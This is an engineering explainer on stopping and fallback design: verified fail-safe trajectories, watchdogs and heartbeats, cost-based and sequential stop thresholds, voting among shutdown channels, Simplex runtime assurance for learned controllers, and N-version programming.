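Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and colleagues developed this rule into a planning method for automated cars. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed at each point, and a fail-safe trajectory is one that ends in a safe state. Althoff had published on the method by 2016. A later paper with Pek calls the approach "online verification", since the car checks each plan while it drives. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planning loop of this kind:

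1. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory in memory.
2. The planner proposes a trajectory in two parts. The first is what the car would like to do until the next planning cycle, and the second leads from there to a safe state.
3. The verifier works out every place that other road users could reach at each moment and checks that the car stays clear of them.
4. If the proposal passes, the car drives the first part and stores the second as its new fail-safe trajectory.
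5. If the proposal fails, the planner shifts the intended acceleration towards the stored fail-safe trajectory and tries again.
6. If no proposal passes, the car follows the stored fail-safe trajectory.

Suppose the illustrative car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry and plans every 0.5 seconds. Driving on for one cycle (10 metres) and then braking fully (25 metres) takes 35 metres, so the plan passes when 40 metres are free. After that cycle only 30 metres are left, and the same plan fails. The planner then tries options milder than full braking and finds that braking at 4 m/s² for one cycle, followed by full braking, takes 29.75 metres, so the car slows down early and can still stop in time. The planning cycle adds to the distance needed, as reaction time does in the stopping formula, so a faster planner can let the car drive on for longer.

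The planner has to choose how hard the car should brake during the stored stop. A gentle stop is more comfortable for passengers but needs more room, so the car has to resort to it more often.

Later work builds the method into larger systems. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), an automated car chooses between separate behaviours, and each behaviour must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. A verifier checks compliance with the car's physical limits and the traffic rules. If a behaviour fails, the car can use the fail-safe trajectory instead. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (2024) covers emergency stops after electrical and electronic failures.

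Parma and colleagues apply the same idea to a robot arm. Their controller measures how a person is moving and accelerating, and predicts the smallest distance that would occur if the arm stopped now. It subtracts the required clearance to get a margin h, which must stay above zero. The controller limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

With γ set to 9.65 per second, a 0.5-metre margin may shrink at up to 4.8 m/s, but a 0.05-metre margin may shrink at only 0.48 m/s. The arm therefore slows as it approaches the limit. If no command satisfies all the constraints, it brakes as hard as it can.

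They compared two versions of this controller with one that followed the usual speed formula, in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds. Under the usual formula, the arm averaged 15% of its programmed pace and completed 41 laps of its task. With the first new version, it completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path. The second version also limited how far the arm could stray, and its mean path error was 63% lower than the first version's. In a trial with a real arm, the reduction was about half. They tested all three controllers with the same recorded human movements, so the comparison doesn't show how people would behave around a faster arm.

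### When the assumptions are wrong

A verified stop is safe only if the car can brake as hard as planned. If the illustrative car plans for 8 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, it needs 50 metres to brake from 20 m/s instead of 25. It is still moving at 14 m/s (51 km/h) at the end of its planned stopping distance, even though every check passed. Always planning for weak braking can avoid this, but the car must then drive more slowly on dry roads as well.

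The planner must also assume limits on how other people move. If it allows for every pedestrian on the pavement sprinting into the road, the car can hardly move in a city. If it allows for less, someone may move faster than it assumed. The robot controller of Parma and colleagues has a similar problem because it assumes that a person's acceleration stays constant during the stop, and relies on a clearance of 0.25 metres to absorb the error. Their arm needs 0.55 seconds to react and stop from 1 m/s. In that time, a person who stands still and then lunges at 2 m/s² (an illustrative figure) covers 0.30 metres, more than the clearance. The usual formula would cover the lunge because it allows for 0.88 metres of walking, but much of the controller's gain in productivity comes from giving up that allowance.

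The planner must also judge correctly where it is safe to stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* acknowledges that a full stop is not always safe. At a railway crossing, for example, the planner has to look for a manoeuvre that ends beyond the tracks.

### Watchdog timers and heartbeats

The planning loop depends on the planner finishing every cycle on time. A planner that crashes cannot report its own failure, so another component has to treat missing output as a reason to stop. A watchdog timer counts down, and a working program keeps restarting it before it runs out. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a corrective action, typically putting the machine in a safe state and rebooting the computer. A heartbeat does the same job between computers. One sends a short message at regular intervals, and the other acts if the messages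 stop.

The check has to run on a timer, because a program that runs only when a message arrives cannot detect that none has come. *Maxwait* (2026) shows this with an emergency-braking program that combines readings from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A timer starts the program, which then uses whatever readings have arrived. The program can detect a missing reading within a fixed maximum wait, even if the whole network has failed, as long as its own computer is still running.

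The fault-tolerant time interval limits how long the timeout can be. In the steering example, the interval is 100 milliseconds and the reaction time is 20. If heartbeats leave every 20 milliseconds and take up to 10 to arrive, one sent just before the fault can arrive 10 milliseconds after it and restart the timer. The timeout must therefore be shorter than 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 milliseconds. Healthy heartbeats can arrive up to 30 milliseconds apart, or 50 if one gets lost. A timeout of 60 milliseconds therefore tolerates one lost message and still meets the deadline, but two lost messages in a row can cause a false stop.

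*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports measured fault-detection times for a system that detects people near robots. With a heartbeat timeout of 50 milliseconds, it detected a lost heartbeat after 51.87 milliseconds. For sensor faults, the developers chose a timeout of 2 seconds to filter out brief disturbances, and detection took 2.01 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in 2 seconds, so this timeout would be far too long if the robot depended on that sensor alone. A second computer keeps monitoring while the first restarts, which takes about 40 seconds. The long timeout is acceptable only if the second computer can still detect the person.

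A watchdog can also fail without anyone noticing. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* shows that the order of failures matters. A working watchdog detects a processor failure and disables the system, but if the watchdog fails first, its failure has no effect until the processor fails too, and then nothing stops the system. Engineers therefore need to test the watchdog from time to time, for example by deliberately withholding its restart signal while the machine is in a safe state.

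Even a working watchdog detects only missing heartbeats. A faulty program can keep sending heartbeats along with wrong data, much as the failed unit on Ariane 5 kept transmitting. A missing signal also isn't always a reason to stop. Spacecraft carry a command-loss timer that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the receiver may have failed, and nobody can reach the spacecraft to repair it, so the spacecraft can switch to back-up radio equipment.

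## How much evidence should trigger a stop

A monitor that requires more evidence causes fewer false stops, where the system halts unnecessarily, but more missed stops, where it keeps running even though the stopping condition is met. How much evidence to require depends on the consequences of each kind of error and how much time there is to decide.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the danger is real. F is the cost of a false stop, compared with rightly carrying on, and M is the cost of a missed stop, compared with stopping in time. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F and carrying on has an expected cost of p·M, so stopping is cheaper when

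p > F / (F + M)

Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same threshold for software that sorts cases into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, along with money.

Suppose, for illustration, that any stop costs one unit in lost production, an accident costs 1,000, and a timely stop prevents the accident. Then F is 1, and M is 999 because stopping in time would also have cost one unit. The threshold is 1/1,000, so the machine should stop as soon as the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%. About 999 in 1,000 of the stops it makes just above that threshold will be false, but the rule still gives the lowest expected cost. A large share of false stops therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is too low.

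M and F both depend on the situation. If braking can only reduce the damage from 1,000 units to 500, M falls to 499 and the threshold doubles to 0.2%. Once the A330 at Brisbane was going too fast to abandon its take-off safely, F was very large, and only a high probability of something worse would have justified a stop.

Elkan warns that people can easily measure the costs from different baselines. His example is a published data set on German bank loans, which assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted. The bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. An engineer who counts lost production as a cost of false stops but not of justified ones makes the same mistake, because both halt production.

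The probability p depends on both the sensor and how common the danger is. Suppose a sensor gives an alarm in 99% of dangerous cases and 0.1% of safe ones, so an alarm is 990 times as likely when the danger is present. If the danger is present in one check out of 100,000, an alarm raises its probability to about 1%, and the machine should stop. If it is present in one check out of ten million, the same alarm raises the probability to only 0.01%, which is below the threshold.

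The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Elkan points out that some common classifiers give estimates too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank cases correctly. In that case, designers can choose the cut-off by testing several on recorded cases. This takes a lot of data when dangers are rare. If the true probability of danger is 0.1%, 1,000 cases contain on average only one dangerous case.

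### Evidence that arrives over time

The formula compares stopping now with not stopping at all, but a monitor that receives a new reading every 10 milliseconds can also wait. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test for this situation, the sequential probability ratio test. For each reading, the monitor divides the probability of that reading if there is a fault by its probability if there is none, then adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running sum. If the sum reaches an upper boundary, the monitor stops the machine. If it falls to a lower boundary, the monitor concludes that there is no fault. Otherwise, it takes another reading.

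Let α be the acceptable probability of a false stop and β that of a missed one. *Distributed Sequential Detection for Gaussian Shift-in-Mean Hypothesis Testing* (2014) gives the usual boundaries:

- upper boundary: ln((1 − β)/α)
- lower boundary: ln(β/(1 − α))

With α = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the boundaries are ln 990 = 6.90 and ln 0.01001 = −4.60. The resulting error rates are only approximately α and β, because the sum usually passes a boundary without landing exactly on it. A designer may want α to be smaller than β even if a missed stop does more harm than a false one, because a machine is healthy most of the time and so has far more opportunities for false stops.

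The steering monitor from the previous section can use this test. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of torque readings are bad when the motor has a fault and 5% are bad when it is healthy. A bad reading is ten times as likely under a fault, so it adds 2.30 to the sum. A good reading subtracts 0.64. Three bad readings in a row bring the sum to 6.91, just enough to shut off the motor. If there is one good reading among them, the monitor needs a fourth bad one. After eight good readings in a row, the monitor concludes that the motor is healthy.

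The test takes between eight and eleven readings on average, with or without a fault. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 22 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average, whether or not there is a fault (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). The proof assumes that readings are independent. If one voltage dip spoils three readings in a row, the monitor counts the same evidence three times and makes a false stop.

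In the steering example, the motor must also be off within the fault-tolerant interval of 100 milliseconds. Eight readings take 80 milliseconds and switching off the motor takes the other 20, so the test would be too slow for many faults, even though no other test is faster on average. The designer needs a clearer signal. If a fault made 99% of readings bad, three readings would be enough in 97% of cases.

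### A fault that begins at an unknown moment

Wald's test assumes that the motor is either faulty or healthy throughout, but most faults begin during operation. If a monitor kept adding up evidence, after an hour of healthy operation the sum would be large and negative, and evidence of a new fault would have to cancel it before the monitor could react. CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative.

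*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the trade-off between false alarms and delay. With a threshold of ln γ, at least γ readings pass on average between false alarms. The average delay after a fault is about ln γ divided by the average evidence per reading, which is 0.83 in the steering example. Allowing one false alarm per year of continuous operation means a γ of about 3.2 billion and a delay of about 26 readings, or 260 milliseconds. With the clearer signal, the delay falls to about 75 milliseconds. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about three readings to the delay with the original signal, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ.

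Both methods require a description of how readings behave after a fault. Some newer tests need only a description of normal behaviour. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply one to machines with controllers trained on data. Such a machine has a barrier function, a score that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and should not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

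1 + stake × change in the score

The monitor must set the stake before it measures the change in the score, and the stake must be small enough that the evidence can't become negative. With a stake of 10, for example, a rise of 0.1 doubles the evidence and a fall of 0.05 halves it. If the evidence starts at 1 and the score does not rise on average, the evidence has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 during a run. The monitor can therefore intervene when the evidence reaches 100. Seven consecutive rises of 0.1 would take it past that threshold.

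This limit holds no matter how often the monitor checks. By contrast, a test with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each independent check has a 63% chance of raising at least one in 1,000 checks. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses tests with the same kind of guarantee to detect when a vision system has lost track of an object.

Cao and colleagues also tried their monitor on a model that controls a robot from images and language. With a predefined intervention, the monitor reduced the number of unsafe runs, and it took only 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm means that the evidence no longer supports the safety argument. It does not predict that the robot is about to enter an unsafe state, and the guarantee does not limit how often the monitor misses a necessary stop.

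*E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to AI agents. It uses scores for the agent's steps so far to judge whether the run will end in a correct answer, and limits how often it flags a run that would have succeeded. Users can limit missed failures instead. If successful and failing runs produce the same pattern of scores, no test based on those scores can do better than guessing.

### Voting among shutdown channels

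Designers can also reduce both kinds of error by adding channels, each of which can detect a danger and signal a stop. Process engineers write "2oo3" for "two out of three", meaning that the plant stops if at least two of its three channels signal a stop. In a 1oo1 arrangement, the plant has one channel, which can stop it alone. In 1oo2, either of two channels can stop the plant, and in 2oo2 both must signal a stop.

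*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) illustrates the trade-off between missed stops and false stops with two shutdown valves, one behind the other in a pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so one can stick without causing a missed stop. But either can also stop the flow by closing for no reason, so the second valve doubles the rate of false stops. If stopping the flow required both valves to close, one stuck valve would cause a missed stop, but one valve closing for no reason would not cause a false stop. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* (Lundteigen and Rausand) shows that a two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement, which stops the system when at least two of three channels call for it, tolerates one channel that fails to call for a stop and also one that calls for a stop falsely.

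The standard approximations for missed stops follow from the probability that a channel has failed without anyone noticing. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which prevent a channel from signaling a stop and are found only by testing. Let τ be the time between tests. At time t after a test, the probability that a channel has failed is about λt, which averages λτ/2 over the interval. The probability that two independent channels have both failed is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3. This is the average probability of failure on demand for 1oo2. A 2oo2 arrangement fails if either channel has failed, so its average is λτ. A 2oo3 arrangement fails if any of its three pairs has failed, so its average is three times that of one pair, or (λτ)².

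Suppose each channel falsely calls for a stop at rate s and takes time r to repair. A two-out-of-two (2oo2) system stops falsely only if one channel fails this way, which happens at a rate of 2s, and the other does the same before the first is repaired, which has a probability of about s·r. The rate of false stops is therefore about 2s²r. The same reasoning gives about 6s²r for a two-out-of-three (2oo3) system.

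The table uses λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, so τ is 8,760 hours. For false stops, it uses illustrative values of s = 10⁻⁵ per hour and r = 24 hours. All failures are independent.

| Voting | Average probability of failure on demand | Result | False-stop rate | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | s | 11 years |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2s | 6 years |
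| 2oo2 | λτ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 2s²r | 24,000 years |
| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6s²r | 7,900 years |

The formulas assume identical channels with constant failure rates, tests that find every hidden failure, and values of λτ and s·r far below 1. They also leave out dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the international standard's fuller formulas, which include these failures and their repair times.

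GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* adds that the false-stop formulas assume someone notices immediately when a single channel calls for a stop, for example through an alarm that compares the channels. If nobody notices that one of three channels is stuck calling for a stop, the 2oo3 arrangement behaves like 1oo2, and one more false signal stops the plant.

### The common-cause share

The long intervals between false stops in the table depend on the channels failing independently, and common-cause failures are not independent. Engineers usually model them by assuming that a share β of each channel's failures affects all channels at once (this β is different from the one in Wald's test). Such failures add βλτ/2 to the average probability of failure on demand for 1oo2 and 2oo3. If β is 5%, they add 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost nine times the probability for 1oo2 with independent failures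 and almost three times the corresponding probability for 2oo3.

The next table includes this share for both kinds of failure. Its last column combines the two errors into a yearly loss, assuming F = 1, M = 999 and, for illustration, one real emergency every ten years.

| Voting | Average probability of failure on demand | Average time between false stops | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 11 years | 0.53 |
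| 1oo2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 years | 0.20 |
| 2oo2 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 230 years | 0.88 |
| 2oo3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 220 years | 0.03 |

With independent failures, 2oo3 was three times as likely as 1oo2 to miss an emergency. Including common-cause failures reduces this difference to about a fifth, and 2oo3 still makes far fewer false stops, so designers use it where both errors are costly. Ignoring the price of the third channel, 1oo2 would be cheaper in this example only if a missed stop cost more than about 37,000 times as much as a false one.

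Field data suggest that a common-cause share of 5% is too low, at least for offshore equipment. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend shares of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, they raise the share from 5% to 12%. In the example, a 1oo2 arrangement is 171 times as reliable in an emergency as a single channel with full independence, 18 times as reliable at 5%, and only eight times as reliable at 12%. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures at all in certain equipment groups, so an average share may not suit a particular plant.

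The share can also differ between missed and false stops. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. They also describe false demands, such as sunlight that a detector mistakes for a fire. Three detectors facing the same sunlight may all signal a stop, and a 2oo3 vote would then not prevent the false stop. Identical software has a similar weakness, and even independently written programs can share errors.

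### When a false stop does harm

Some engineers treat stopping too often as erring on the side of safety. This matches the terminology of IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, which classes a failure that triggers the safety function unnecessarily as a "safe failure". This view is reasonable for a factory press, because an unnecessary stop only interrupts production.

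Some stops are themselves dangerous. In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) list the consequences of such stops as lost production, stress on equipment, and hazards while the plant is being restored. Their lecture slides include two more examples, the false closure of a valve on the outlet of a production separator and an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Ariane 5 Flight 501 was lost after both inertial units shut themselves down, although their hardware was sound.

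Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). The driver behind would have needed a gap of 30 metres to avoid this. That driver bears part of the harm but had no influence on the threshold, so a designer who counts only harm to the front car's passengers will set F too low.

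False stops can also lead to missed stops. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a shutdown function may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. If they bypass the 1oo2 arrangement above for one week a year, it is unavailable 1.9% of the time. This is about 80 times the arrangement's calculated probability of failure on demand, and more than four times the probability for a single channel that nobody bypasses. Ye, like Lundteigen and Rausand, describes these harms but doesn't count how often they occur, so the bypass figures show only how large the effect could be.

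A defender of the threshold formula can reply that it already covers all of this, provided that F includes every loss a false stop causes. Suppose one false stop in 100 leads to a restart accident as bad as a missed stop. F then rises from 1 to about 11, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If a false stop is as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 50%. The same reasoning applies when a safeguard falsely blocks an AI agent's action.

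The reply is right about a single decision, but F isn't fixed. Operators may tolerate one false stop a year and bypass the system after ten, so F depends on how often false stops occur, which in turn depends on the threshold. A designer therefore has to estimate the rate of false stops at a proposed threshold, work out F at that rate, and adjust the threshold until it is consistent with F. Process plants also limit the rate directly. According to Ye, their functional safety standard, IEC 61511, requires the specification of each safety function to state its maximum allowable rate of false stops.

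## How redundant fallbacks keep a system running

A system that keeps running after a fault needs a way to detect the fault, a backup that can take over, and a way to switch to it. Fallback designs differ in how they provide these parts and in what the system loses when it switches.

### Standby, voting and degraded modes

The simplest redundant system has two channels that calculate the same output. If the outputs differ, at least one channel is wrong. The comparison doesn't reveal which, as Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch point out in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*, but it is enough to trigger a stop. Knight and Leveson described two systems of this kind in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their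 results differed. The Airbus A310 disconnects the computer control of its slats and flaps if two programs disagree by more than a set amount, and the crew can land safely using back-up procedures.

To continue after a fault, designers can use two such pairs, with one as a hot standby:

1. Both pairs run all the time on the same inputs, and one of them controls the machine.
2. The two computers in each pair compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, the pair goes silent.
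3. When the controlling pair goes silent, a switch passes the standby pair's commands to the actuators.
4. The machine keeps its full performance but has no standby left, so another mismatch forces a stop or a different fallback.

Heinrich and colleagues simulated a related design for a car, with two control units that each run two copies of the software. After 12 months, the simulated system had been available 99.8% of the time, but the probability that it had never failed was only about 86%. Availability is higher because it includes the time after a restart has repaired a failure. For a car at speed, the probability of never failing matters more, since even a brief failure can cause a crash.

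Majority voting applies the two-out-of-three rule to channel outputs. At every cycle, a voter passes on the output that at least two of the three channels support. If one channel is wrong, the other two outvote it, so its error never reaches the actuators. Engineers call this masking. The system can keep working without diagnosing the fault, but the two remaining channels can't outvote a second error. Voting also requires healthy channels to agree. If one channel's plan passes an obstacle on the left and another's passes it on the right, both plans may be safe, but they don't form a majority.

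A system can also give up less important functions. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that a car whose driving computer fails could shut down its entertainment system and run the driving function on that hardware. Spacecraft have a longer ladder of responses, because nobody on Earth can react quickly enough to most faults:

- Level 0: a unit corrects the fault itself.
- Level 1: the subsystem detects the fault from outside the unit and switches to a spare.
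- Level 2: the subsystem or the whole platform deals with a fault that the lower levels could not fix.
- Level 3: the spacecraft switches to a spare processor module after a software or processor failure.
- Level 4: after hardware failures or several serious faults that it cannot handle alone, the spacecraft enters a safe mode and waits for the ground station.

### The Simplex architecture

Standby and voting usually rely on channels of similar ability. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs two unequal ones. Its first purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

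- a high-performance controller, which nobody has verified and which normally runs the system
- a safe controller, which is simple enough to analyse and may do little more than bring the system to a halt
- a safety monitor, which watches the state of the system and decides which controller's commands reach the actuators

The monitor only has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the system, so it doesn't need to detect whether the high-performance controller is faulty. The states from which recovery is possible form the safe controller's region of attraction, which engineers can estimate with a Lyapunov function V. This function assigns zero to the target state and a positive number to every other state. If the safe controller makes V fall over time at every non-target state where V is below some limit, a system that starts below that limit stays below it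 and moves towards the target.

As an illustration, take a cart on a track that ends 1 metre to either side of the centre. Let x be its position in metres and v its velocity in metres per second. The safe controller sets the acceleration to −x − v, which pushes the cart towards the centre and damps its motion. A suitable Lyapunov function is

V = x² + x·v + v²

Differentiating V over time and inserting the controller's acceleration gives

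rate of change of V = −x² − x·v − v² = −V

The safe controller therefore always makes V decrease. At a given position, V is smallest when v = −x/2, where it equals 0.75x², so V is at least 0.75 at either end of the track. If V is below 0.75 when the safe controller takes over, the cart can never reach either end. By the same calculation, the cart needs an acceleration of at most 1 m/s², so a motor with that limit is strong enough.

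The monitor has to switch slightly before V reaches 0.75, because the high-performance controller keeps acting between checks. With an acceleration of up to 1 m/s² in the worst direction, V can rise by at most 2.6 per second. If the monitor checks every 0.02 seconds, V can rise by up to about 0.05 before the next check, so a threshold of 0.69 keeps it below 0.75.

| Position | Velocity | V | Controller in charge |
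|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.4 m/s outwards | 0.61 | High-performance |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s outwards | 0.91 | Safe |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s inwards | 0.31 | High-performance |

The rule is cautious. In the second row, V is above the limit, but the safe controller would still stop the cart at about 0.7 metres, well short of the end. A Lyapunov function guarantees recovery inside the region it defines, but recovery may also be possible from outside it. The closer that region comes to covering all the states from which recovery is possible, the longer the high-performance controller can keep running.

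The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control as soon as V fell below 0.69, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, and Nesti and colleagues warn that this can make the system unstable. The monitor can instead wait until V falls to a lower value, such as 0.3, which takes about 0.8 seconds in the example.

### Learned controllers in the first role

Engineers now use the name runtime assurance for designs that monitor an unverified function and override it when necessary. The standard practice ASTM F3269 describes how to use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems with complex functions. The approach suits neural networks, which can perform well but are hard to verify.

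Nesti and colleagues put a neural controller in the first role and isolated it from the rest of the system. The network runs under Linux, while the sensors, actuators, monitor and safe controller run in a separate domain, typically under an operating system with predictable timing. If the network responds too late, the monitor can switch to the safe controller, just as it would for a dangerous command. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned component. However, both domains share one chip, so if it failed, the neural controller and its fallback would both stop working.

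The group could estimate the pendulum's recoverable region with a Lyapunov function. For the rover, they used limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles, because it is difficult to write equations that cover every unsafe situation. The underlying problem, according to Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, is that Simplex assumes engineers can determine the safe region at design time, but a car in traffic can meet situations that nobody listed in advance.

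Researchers have recently tried to reduce unnecessary switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a mobile robot with several verified controllers to choose from and a safe region constructed while it runs. This lets a learned controller operate in more states, and the robot remained safe when the researchers injected faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the learned and safe parts cooperate in perceiving the surroundings. More communication between them may avoid needless fallbacks, but it also creates another path by which an error could spread.

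Runtime assurance should also let developers retrain or replace a learned controller without repeating the whole safety argument, since that argument rests on the monitor and the safe controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used certification pattern fails to provide this benefit. The benefit is certainly fragile if the monitor can miss dangers, because a miss rate measured with the old controller may not hold for a new one that brings the system into different states.

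### Independent programs that fail together

Identical copies of a program fail on the same input, as both inertial units did on Ariane 5 Flight 501. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which takes radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 values each program produced per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

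Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once. The difference between 126 and 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that these programs failed independently.

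Four programs made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one program overlooked that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

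Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said the programming process was casual, the task too small and the testing inadequate. They also claimed that their own experiments at UCLA had produced different results. In one, they had found a single identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

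Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had followed the published method. Their programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates. They could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Counting identical faults isn't enough to test it, because different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA-led study in which one of the critics took part, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, tested 20 programs and, according to Knight and Leveson, reached the same conclusion they had.

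Knight and Leveson counted a three-program system as failed whenever two of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Critics objected that a voter given three different answers would output nothing, which is better than a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no output is also a failure. The critics' distinction matters a great deal for a railway signal, which can stop trains by turning red, but an aircraft's flight controls need an answer either way.

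Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, from an average of 0.07% of inputs for a single program to 0.004% for a group of three. The programs' failure counts imply that if they had failed independently, voting would have reduced the rate to about 0.0001%, a factor of more than 600. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates the most critical systems require, which for aircraft are around one in a billion per hour.

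In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They asked for 69 programs, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs contained the same geometric error. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

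The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. However, one bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and never on more than 419. Voting was very effective against an occasional bad program but did almost nothing when two of the three programs shared a mistake.

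### Coverage and hidden faults

Coverage is the probability that a system detects a fault and switches successfully, given that the fault has occurred. Suppose each of two units has a probability q of failing during a mission, and the coverage is c. The system fails if the main unit fails and either the switch-over or the standby fails too:

probability of system failure = q × [1 − c·(1 − q)]

If q is 1%, perfect coverage gives a failure probability of 0.01%, a hundred times better than a single unit. With 95% coverage it is 0.06%, only 17 times better. Even a perfect standby would only reduce this to 0.05%, because the remaining failures come from faults the system doesn't handle. Improving detection would therefore reduce failures far more than adding a third unit.

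The switch can also fail. Suppose two channels each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the single switch between them fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Over 10,000 hours without repair, the probability that both channels fail is about 0.9%, and the probability that the switch fails is 1%. Although the switch is ten times as reliable as a channel, it contributes about as much risk as the loss of both channels. Designers therefore keep the switch simple and often duplicate it.

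A backup that seldom runs may have failed long before anyone needs it. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a single shutdown channel tested every τ hours has an average unavailability of about λτ/2, which is 4.4% for yearly tests and about 0.01% for daily ones. A hot standby runs continuously, but this reveals failures only if something checks its output.

Masking can also hide faults. A three-channel system that loses one channel behaves as before, so unless the voter reports the disagreement, nobody knows that the next fault could be dangerous. If each channel fails at rate λ and none is repaired, the three-channel system lasts 5/(6λ) on average, which is shorter than the 1/λ average for a single channel. Voting is more reliable early on, but the advantage disappears after about 0.7/λ. Over a long service life, the benefit comes from replacing a failed channel before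 a second one fails.

### Four designs for a driverless car

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) shows how these weaknesses combine. The researchers, from the University of Florence and the company TTTech Auto, modelled four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision.

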